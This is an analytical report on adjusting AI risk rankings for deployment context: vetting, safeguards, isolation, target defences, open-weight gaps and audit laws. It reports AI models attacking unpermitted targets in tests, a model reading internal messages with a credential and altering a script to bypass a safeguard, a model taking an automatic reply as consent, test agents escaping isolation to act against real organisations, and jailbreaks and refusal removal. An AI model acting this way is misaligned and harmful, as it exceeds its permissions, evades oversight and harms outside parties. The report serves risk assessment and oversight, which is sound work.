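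When the deployment environment determines both a model's zone and what that zone permits, a rating can be used to justify removing the restrictions it depends on. Suppose a model is green only because access is limited to 50 vetted users. Green permits routine deployment, so the developer opens the model to everyone and removes the restriction that made it green. To avoid this, each rating should list the restrictions it depends on and lapse when any of them changes.

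The published results mostly rate models instead of deployments. Shanghai AI Lab judged 18 models against the same risk thresholds, though anyone could download some of them and others were available only through their developers. It did not assign a risk zone to collusion between AI agents, because capability alone was not enough to assess that risk. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the risks that did get a zone. For example, a model that can help with hacking is a bigger problem if its developer can't withdraw it.

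### Who can get access

Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a more specific rule in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They assign each tool one of four risk levels, and the level determines who may use it. The rule is looser for access through an API, which lets people send requests to a model without getting a copy of it.

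| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

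A level 2 tool might be a general model of protein sequences that nobody has validated in experiments. A level 4 tool might be a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data. Users might only need an institutional email address to show they are legitimate at level 2, but at level 4 the developer would also check their identity documents, scientific background and project plans.

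This scheme requires one level less vetting for API access than for full access. The reasoning is sound, because the host can watch for unusual requests, keep the safeguards in place and cut people off. But the size of the reduction is a judgement. Nobody has measured whether API access with light vetting is as safe as full access with heavy vetting, and the answer probably varies between tools.

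Withholding a tool's weights also gives less protection if people can rebuild the tool. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate biological tools from limited published information. If agents can recreate a tool, managed access should lower the ranking of findings about it by less.

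The number of users that vetting turns away is a poor measure of how much it reduces risk, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose a public model has 100 attackers among its users. Ninety are novices with a 1% chance of success each, and ten are skilled, with a 20% chance each. The expected number of successes is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. If vetting keeps out all the novices and two of the skilled attackers, it removes 92% of the attackers but lowers the expected number of successes by only 45%, to 1.6.

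Vetting should count for more against CB-1, Anthropic's threat model for people with a basic technical background, than against CB-2, because a well-resourced team can hire people with real publications and institutional addresses.

### Tools, autonomy and scale

Tools raise the probability of success, especially for attackers who couldn't carry out the steps themselves. Autonomy mostly raises the number of attempts, because someone who could only supervise one attack at a time can leave 20 agents running overnight. Limiting autonomy does less to stop an expert. AISI has observed that a human steering the agent could improve on the results models achieve alone, so the limit might slow a skilled attacker without making success much less likely.

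Scale can turn a tiny failure rate into a regular event. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra model through a simulation of its staff's coding tasks and counted signs of serious misbehaviour. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, there were 34 such flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. A small company that runs 100 tasks a day would expect a flag about every 16 days. A service that runs a million tasks a day would expect about 630 flags daily. The two deployments have the same rate, but the larger one has 10,000 times as many occasions for harm. (A flag is a warning sign, and most flags may lead to no damage.)

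Some risks do not grow in proportion to use. Doubling the number of users might double fraud, but it would barely change the danger from a state laboratory that already has an account.

### Internal use

Restricting a model to its developer's staff can move a finding down or up. It leaves few potential attackers, but staff may run the model with fewer safeguards and give it access to the company's own code, messages and servers. In OpenAI's simulation, the flagged cases included Astra using a login credential to read internal messages and altering a script to get past a safeguard on live systems. A mistake of that kind inside an AI company could affect every later model.

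Internal use also begins before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it hadn't yet released. A ranking that adds a model only on its release date misses the period when the developer knows least about it. Internal use should have its own entry from the first day, which should assume fewer human attackers and give more weight to theft of the model and to actions the model takes without permission.

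### The defences of likely targets

Good defences make attacks less likely to succeed and can limit the damage when they do. How much they help depends on the model, as AISI found with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, gave it much stronger protection than its earlier network, The Last Ones, and did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

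Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even with only 12 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate starts at about 74%. So an assessor could have justified ranking a finding about Sol much lower because of these defences, but a finding about either Astra model hardly any lower.

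The test hardly covered other defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits. The most important is that no person or AI was watching the network and responding to attacks. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, so a finding should still move down for a bank that has one.

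Other limits suggest that the results may understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

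Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found an upper limit in a different set of tests, which used current off-the-shelf software and hardware. Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the "elite" ones. These results are compatible with AISI's because the targets differ. The word "hardened" is too vague to justify ranking a finding lower unless the assessor says what the defences are and who has tested them.

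Average defences can also be misleading because attackers choose their targets, so the discount for defences should depend on which targets the attacker in the threat model would choose. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into each of 90 well-defended companies and a 50% chance with each of ten weak ones, for an average of 5.9%. An attacker who wants any victim and can recognise the weak companies has a 50% chance, while one who wants the secrets of a particular well-defended company has a 1% chance.

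Price also affects the number of attempts. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so $10,000 would pay for about 23 successful runs with the first model and 59 with the second. An assessor who assumed that cost would limit attackers would have to revise that assumption with each new model.

### How much credit should safeguards earn?

Developers often report what share of dangerous requests a model refuses, but this rate can greatly overstate protection. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the user long before the hundredth attempt. So we can't infer from the rate how long the safeguard would hold up against someone who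 keeps trying.

The time skilled testers need to get past a safeguard is more informative than whether they can get past it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers could bypass every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method that works across many dangerous requests) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which AISI's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

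If a safeguard takes six hours of expert work to bypass, it will put off most casual misusers and should move the finding down a lot for them, but very little for a criminal group that can work on it for a month. If the group publishes its method, casual misusers no longer have to do that work, so how far the finding should move down also depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the problem.

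Several safeguards together can also be weaker than they look. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still do. An assessor should multiply the two rates only if someone has tested the filters together and found that their mistakes are unrelated.

It therefore seems reasonable to base a safeguard's credit on how well the version people will use withstands attacks by skilled testers, and to set the credit separately for each type of attacker. As in AIVSS, an untested safeguard should get little or no credit. This will sometimes underrate a good safeguard, but the developer can fix that by having it tested.

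### Reporting both results

A single result with the safeguards on can't show whether a model refused to help or didn't know how. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, therefore argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report results with and without safeguards. SecureBio similarly asks to test both versions of a model. The tests with safeguards on should include attempts to defeat them.

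FAR.AI demonstrated the idea on four older models. It tested their knowledge of hazardous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger the safety filters. Then it rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied. For illustration, it treated knowledge scores above 60% and compliance rates above 20% as concerning.

| Model | Knowledge | Compliance | FAR.AI's interpretation |
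|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Appears safe through an API if the weights stay secure |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | May be safe with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | May be safe with broader access |

GPT-4o and o1 would rank roughly equal on knowledge alone, as would o1 and Gemini on compliance alone. Judging knowledge, compliance and the access route together separates all three models. With this combined ranking, o1 would join GPT-4o at the top of the list if OpenAI lost control of o1's weights, because the model's compliance figure would stop mattering.

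The thresholds are arbitrary, as FAR.AI says, and Claude is only five points below the one for knowledge. FAR.AI also had no access to versions without safeguards, so its knowledge scores are a substitute for the "before" result. A high score on written questions may not lead to much practical help, as the laboratory trial with novices showed. The method would work better if the first column showed a capability level for a specific threat model and the second showed the results of a serious attempt to break the safeguards.

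### Why refusals count for little with open weights

Refusal training and filters limit misuse only while the developer controls how people run the model. Once the weights are public, users can train the refusals away, switch off any separate filter and share the altered copy. Nobody can monitor their requests or ban them. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

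A finding about an open-weight model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests should rank close to where it would if the model refused none, because users can remove the refusals. It should rank slightly lower only because removing them takes effort. That effort could matter for a novice who wouldn't know how to do it, but it matters less once someone else posts a copy with the refusals already removed.

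Developers can try to leave out the dangerous knowledge instead. AISI tested this on protein models by filtering their initial training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable" if someone trains the model further. Filtering could move a finding lower than refusals would, because an attacker has to find the missing data and train the model on it. To decide how much lower, testers should try to restore the capability themselves and record the data, money and skill required.

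### Astra with its classifiers off

In September 2026, AISI published a test in which GPT-6 Astra, running a hacking exercise with its cyber classifiers switched off, attacked simulated targets that it had no permission to attack. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). When AISI made the limits of the exercise clearer, Astra still did this occasionally.

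OpenAI's classifiers are supposed to block such behaviour, so 29.2% measures inherent risk. The rate with the classifiers on depends on how many of the attacks they would stop. AISI's test doesn't measure that, but the rate is easy to calculate under different assumptions.

| Share of attacks that the classifiers stop | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
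| 99% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

If Sol ran without classifiers, Astra's classifiers would have to stop about 78% of its attacks to bring its rate down to Sol's. This is probably achievable, but an assessor shouldn't assume it. The classifiers might be worse at spotting an attack that the model starts by itself during legitimate work than one that a user openly requests. A blocked model might also try another way to carry out the attack. The best way to find out is to repeat the same test with the classifiers on.

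Even then, the result wouldn't be the rate for ordinary customers, because AISI drew on earlier incidents to find this behaviour and most people don't ask a model to hack anything. The model may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, which could have made it either more or less careful.

The order reversed in OpenAI's simulation of its own coding tasks, where OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol. Socket gives the figures as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test is closer to the intended use for a company that wants help with everyday programming, although OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. AISI's test is more relevant to a security firm that runs Astra with relaxed safeguards. Ranking the models only by which is "better behaved" would mislead one of these two companies.

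A requirement for human approval should lower a finding's rank only if the software makes the model wait for approval and a person actually reads the request. In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as consent. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An attentive person who said no might have stopped some of Astra's attacks, but would have had no such chance with Sol.

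### When isolation fails

An isolated test environment is supposed to prevent any damage to outsiders, whatever the model does inside it, but in July 2026 models in three organisations' tests reached real systems.

- At OpenAI, the agents that compromised Hugging Face were running with cyber safeguards that the company had deliberately weakened for the test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The most capable model involved was not yet public.
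- Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A configuration mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet.
- At AISI, agents took what AISI's *Incident Report* describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) puts the number of documented actions at 19, by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

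These failures had different causes. The agents got through OpenAI's barrier, Anthropic's was missing by mistake, and AISI had switched internet access on so that its agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions for AISI's agents specified which networks they could attack and listed several systems as off limits. AISI was therefore relying on the models to obey, which shouldn't lower a finding's rank as much as physical disconnection from the internet.

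In all three cases, the environment that seemed to justify a low rating was also the reason for running the models with weaker safeguards, so less protection remained if the isolation failed. An assessor should ask how likely the isolation is to fail and what would happen if it did. If isolation prevents all outside harm when it works but fails in one out of every 200 tests, the discount for it can't be more than 99.5%, and a developer that runs thousands of tests should expect failures.

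The cyber skills that make a model dangerous also help it escape isolation. AISI warned after the Astra test that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. A discount for isolation that was reasonable for Sol may therefore be too large for Astra. The discount should shrink as cyber capability rises, unless testers have tried to break out of that environment with a model at least as strong.

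### When a discount expires

Some reasons for ranking a finding lower stop applying even if nothing goes wrong with the deployment. If only vetted customers can use the best hacking model, few attackers have access to that level of skill. That changes when an equally capable model becomes available for download.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The gap was about seven months on simulated networks, but AISI considers that evidence weaker because it comes from fewer scenarios. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune them for either kind of test.

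If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, a cyber capability that first appeared in a closed model in September 2026 would be available in open weights between January and April 2027. A vetted deployment of the original model would still be low-risk in itself, because its users would be the same people. But restricting access to it would no longer keep the capability from others, and potential victims would need to have their defences ready. The estimate of the gap comes from two kinds of cyber test, so it shouldn't be applied to biology without separate evidence.

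Discounts for a target's defences can become outdated even faster. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Every cyber discount should have a review date, and four months seems a sensible maximum interval. A new model, a published jailbreak or a change in the safeguards should trigger an earlier review.

### Does a release matter less if rivals offer the same thing?

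A developer might argue that its model deserves a low rank because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The argument has merit if a free model without safeguards already gives criminals everything the new one would. Expected harm is supposed to measure the difference a decision makes, and here that difference is close to zero because withholding the new model would prevent no crimes. Withholding it would also deprive defenders of a useful tool and use up attention that could go to a capability nobody else has released.

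But "the same help" has to mean the same capability, available to the same attackers at a similar price and with safeguards that are no stronger. A rival's well-filtered model doesn't make an unfiltered one harmless. The rival's model should also be just as permanently available. A rival that offers a dangerous capability through an API can still fix the problem quickly, but a developer that matches it by releasing open weights makes the capability available permanently.

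Even when all of this is true, every developer can use the argument to excuse itself at the same time. Suppose two companies offer the same capability, attackers use it to cause $100 million of damage a year, and either model alone would be enough for all of it. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the damage. The marginal risks add up to zero, even though the two models together account for the full $100 million. One alternative is to average each company's added damage over the possible orders of release. The first company to release adds $100 million and the second adds nothing, so each is responsible for $50 million.

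A series of small increases creates a similar problem. If each new model raises expected damage by only 5% over what is already available, every release looks minor, but 15 releases more than double the expected damage.

Companies' own policies have allowed for this argument. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, let it reduce its required safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the rival had done so and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

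The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it still lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can meet the condition by being only slightly more protective. The safeguard therefore depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent document, once had a similar clause. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards in such a case because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic first had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 rewrite also dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A competitor's progress doesn't make Anthropic's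 model any safer, though the change may be realistic about what one company can achieve by stopping alone.

A ranking should therefore show absolute and marginal risk in separate columns. Marginal risk can help a developer decide whether holding back one release would do any good. But low marginal risk shouldn't remove a capability from the list, because a hospital defending itself against AI-assisted attacks faces the same danger whether one company offers the tool or five do.

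## How can an outsider check a context adjustment?

Many context adjustments depend on facts that only the developer knows, such as who has an account or how well a filter works. The developer also usually benefits when a finding about its model moves down the ranking. An outsider therefore needs to know whether the developer recorded the adjustment, whether someone else can repeat the arithmetic, and whether the facts behind it are true.

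A document can show that a result was adjusted for context. To repeat the calculation, an outsider also needs the unadjusted result, the adjustment rule and every number used in it. Checking the facts behind the adjustment usually means looking beyond the document, at access logs or the running system.

### A correct calculation from a false claim

Suppose a model called Aspen breaks into a simulated company network in 20 of 50 runs with its safeguards off. Its developer estimates that if anyone could use Aspen, 100 criminals would each use it to attempt five break-ins a year. If real networks were as easy to break into as the simulated one, 40% of those 500 attempts would succeed, or 200 break-ins a year.

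However, the developer offers Aspen only to organisations it has vetted, and it expects vetting to keep out 95 of the 100 criminals. The other five would manage 5 × 5 × 40% = 10 break-ins a year. The developer moves the finding down its list and publishes all these numbers, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

One of the vetted customers has built Aspen into an app that anyone can join with an email address. If 30 of the excluded criminals find the app, 35 criminals in total have access and the expected number of break-ins is 70. The developer may not know about the app, so the claim can be false even if nobody lied.

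An outsider might find this mistake by trying to reach Aspen without going through vetting, or by looking in the developer's logs for a customer whose requests seem to come from thousands of unrelated people. Reading the published calculation more carefully wouldn't reveal it, because the numbers are consistent.

Real claims about deployment can be wrong in the same way. Anthropic's supposedly isolated test environment turned out to be connected to the internet. If an assessor had ranked a finding lower because of the isolation, the adjustment would have rested on a false claim, even if the paperwork was complete and the arithmetic correct.

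### A record for each adjustment

A short record would let outsiders see what the developer changed and why. This one is for Aspen, before anyone discovers the app.

| Entry | Aspen |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted result | 20 of 50 runs succeeded with safeguards off. With public access, this implies 200 break-ins a year (100 criminals × 5 attempts × 40%). |
| Feature claimed | Only vetted organisations can use the model. |
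| Size of the change | The number of criminals falls by 95%, so break-ins fall from 200 to 10 a year. |
| Evidence | Outside testers sent 40 applications from fake organisations, and the vetting staff rejected 38. |
| Who decided | The chief risk officer. The head of sales saw the decision but had no vote. |
| Was the rule fixed before the result was known? | Yes. The developer gave the rule to an outside institute a week before testing began: reduce the number of criminals by the share of fake applications that staff reject. |
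| What cancels the adjustment | A new access route, a customer who passes access on, a failed retest, or four months without a review. |

The unadjusted result has to stay in the record so that a reader who rejects the adjustment can undo it. The developer also needs a default for when somebody finds the app, and the estimate should then go back to the unadjusted 200 until the developer has worked out how many people were using it.

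The date of the rule matters because a developer that already knows the result can choose a rule that brings it within the limit. If the result were 200 break-ins a year and the limit were 25, the developer would know that it needed a discount of at least 87.5%, and it could look for a feature that seemed to justify one. This is much harder if the developer gave the rule to somebody else before it knew the result.

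The evidence in the record is decent but has two weaknesses. One is the small sample of 40 applications. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of fake applications that get through is about 0.6% to 17%, so an outsider can recalculate the result using the less favourable end.

| Assumption | Criminals with access | Break-ins per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting stops 95% | 5 | 10 |
| Vetting stops 83% | 17 | 34 |
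| Vetting stops 95%, but the app lets in another 30 | 35 | 70 |

If another finding on the list stood at 25 break-ins a year, Aspen would rank below it under the developer's assumption and above it under the weaker one. The evidence isn't enough to determine their order, so the list should show them as tied.

The other weakness is that the evidence covers only part of the claim. Fake applications test how well the staff vet applicants, but not whether people can get in another way, as the criminals who reached Aspen did. A careful reader could notice this gap from the record alone, without knowing that the app exists.

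### Checking the facts

Outsiders can check some claims without the developer's help, but not others.

| Claim | What anyone can do | What the developer's cooperation adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Try to get past the safeguards on the public service | Comparison with a version that has no safeguards |
| Only vetted users have access | Look for resellers and leaked accounts | Fake applications, customer lists and logs |
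| The test environment is isolated | Very little | Inspection of the network and attempts to break out |
| Only staff use the model | Very little | Access logs and interviews with staff |

An unreleased model is hard to check from outside, even though its low rating may depend entirely on the developer's claim that nobody else can use it. A ranking could mark each adjustment as "verified by an outsider", "verified by the developer" or "not verified", so that readers can decide how much to discount claims that only the developer has checked.

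### The STREAM reporting standard

An adjustment is only as reliable as the test result it starts from, and developers often publish too little about their tests for outsiders to judge them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how model reports, also called system cards, should describe chemical and biological evaluations. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

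STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the report must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, a sample question, and which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, how the developer created the grading criteria, and how often human graders agreed |
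| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and how testers tried to get the best performance |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did on the test and who they were, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

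No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Some apply only if people grade the answers, others apply only if a model does, and the baseline criteria depend on whether there was a human comparison. A test with one kind of grader would have to meet 22 or 23.

Each criterion earns one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it partly does, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report gets partial credit for stating whether a score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. Full credit requires the specific score ranges, a reason for choosing them, and a statement of whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

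McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a laboratory troubleshooting test. Before running it, the developer registers with an outside body how it will interpret the score. A score below 60%, the level of novices with an undergraduate science degree, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of that ability and would lead to further testing. A developer could treat context adjustments the same way, registering the size of a discount and the evidence required for it before the test.

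Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about modifying a particular pathogen. STREAM doesn't deduct points for omitting them if the developer gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and confirms this in the model report. The third party then provides a statement, called an attestation, about the information.

Attestation could also help with context adjustments. A developer can't publish its customer list or the weak points of its filters, but an institute could examine them and publish a statement about what it found. The statement should describe how the institute checked, because "we sent 40 fake applications and two got through" is much stronger evidence than "we received the vetting records".

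STREAM's main gap for ranking deployments is that it covers test conditions but largely omits how the model will be used. A report must disclose which safeguards were active during testing, but none of the 28 criteria requires it to state who will be able to use the released model, how they will access it, with which tools, or whether different customers get different safeguards. A developer could describe a test of Aspen in exemplary detail and then explain in one sentence that the risk is low because access is limited.

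This is partly because version 1 of the standard is for benchmarks, not trials with human participants or attempts to break safeguards, and counts only information in a single document. It also grades the reporting rather than the evaluation, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

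Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, is an example of a company producing misleading safety evidence. A reporting standard would make this kind of deception riskier, because companies would have to commit to specific statements. But a company willing to falsify its results can also falsify the details in its report, so someone else still has to test the cars.

### What companies commit themselves to

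A developer that has a rule for adjusting findings would naturally put it in its safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

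The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by making commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

| Area | Median | Best practice from every company combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
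| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk analysis and evaluation, the area most relevant to context adjustments, has the lowest combined score. Companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing AI risks may still be under development.

The researchers think a framework should state the most risk a company will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on this, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated limit, an outsider can repeat the arithmetic of an adjustment and still not know whether the result is low enough.

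Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the risk crosses a threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching level. For Aspen, the rule might be that once the model succeeds in 30% of runs, the developer can offer it only if vetting rejects at least 90% of fake applications. An outsider could check whether the developer followed that rule. Most frameworks instead use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, so a developer can comply almost whatever it does.

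The researchers also found that some companies had weakened the commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from reasonable updating unless the company publishes a list of changes. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks includes sections on record keeping, public documentation and a changelog. Adjustment records would fit well in these sections, since an unannounced change to the discount for vetting could change the ranking of many findings at once.

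The assessors' scores and weights are also judgements. The four combined scores in the table average 54%, the same as the published overall figure. Without any change to the companies' policies, the overall figure would be 58% if governance counted twice as much as each of the other areas, or 51% if risk analysis did. Different weights could also change the order of two companies with different strengths, such as one with good governance but vague thresholds and one with clear thresholds but weak governance.

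Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective, that they looked for commitments without judging their quality, and that a company may not do what its framework promises. To let others check their judgements, they published a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Developers could do the same for their adjustments, and most would need far fewer than 780 entries.

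### Who is allowed to look?

Several new laws and promises give outsiders more access to developers' risk assessments. They differ in who gets access and whether those people could see a context adjustment.

| Arrangement | Starting date | Who can look | Could they see the adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | The EU's AI Office | Yes, if the model report includes it |
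| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Probably |
| California AB 1405 | 2029 | Registered auditors | Only if the audit covers it |
| California SB 813 | 2027 | Independent assessors, if a developer volunteers | Possibly, depending on the assessment |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | Evaluators inside the companies | Potentially, depending on their access |

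#### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

The *Code of Practice* (2025), read here in an unofficial copy maintained by vice-chair Alexander Zacherl, says that developers who sign must send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market and must keep it up to date. The report covers how they assessed the risks and what they did to reduce them, so an adjustment for vetted access should appear in it. Small companies may give less detail.

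The public gets much less. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies publish summaries with high-level descriptions of their results and safeguards. Such a summary might show that Aspen has restricted access, but it probably wouldn't give an outsider enough detail to repeat the calculation.

Developers also have to define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to use vetting to move Aspen into a lower tier, and would have to argue openly that the risk is acceptable despite the tier. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two of them could reach opposite decisions about the same risk.

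The Code contains its own context adjustment. It exempts a developer from its security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Outsiders can test the downloadable model themselves, but they need access to the developer's model to compare the two. The result may also depend on the test, since a model can be worse at most tasks but better at a dangerous one.

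#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the laws in California and New York and finds that only Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these developers as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits are annual and begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

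The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor could probably see Aspen's adjustment, because the Act requires developers to explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Repeating the calculation may be harder, because the developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying.

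The bigger limitation is that the auditor only has to determine whether the developer complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework's rules are any good. If Aspen's developer had promised to "take access restrictions into account as appropriate", the auditor could hardly find that it had broken the promise. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low scores, which suggests that this problem will be common.

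Annual audits may also be too infrequent. If a cyber discount expires after four months, a developer could introduce it, rely on it and drop it between two audits. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries go to the state's emergency management agency and aren't public.

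The Act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives developers a reason to check claims like "only vetted organisations can use Aspen" before publishing them. A developer that didn't know about the app might still qualify for the good-faith exception, especially if it had looked for unauthorised access.

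The definition of catastrophic risk also adjusts for what people can find elsewhere. It excludes information from a model if a similar version is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot, which prevents AI companies from using each other's models as an excuse. An auditor can verify the claim by finding the textbook, although people may disagree about whether its version is "substantially similar".

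#### Auditors in California

California passed two laws in September 2026 about the people who do this checking. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 sets rules for audits but doesn't require any developer to have one. If another law or a contract leads to an audit that covers Aspen's access controls, the auditor would have to document the basis for the results and describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the report to the company it audited but doesn't have to release it to the public. An outsider who obtained the report could see whether the auditor had examined the logs or only read the policy.

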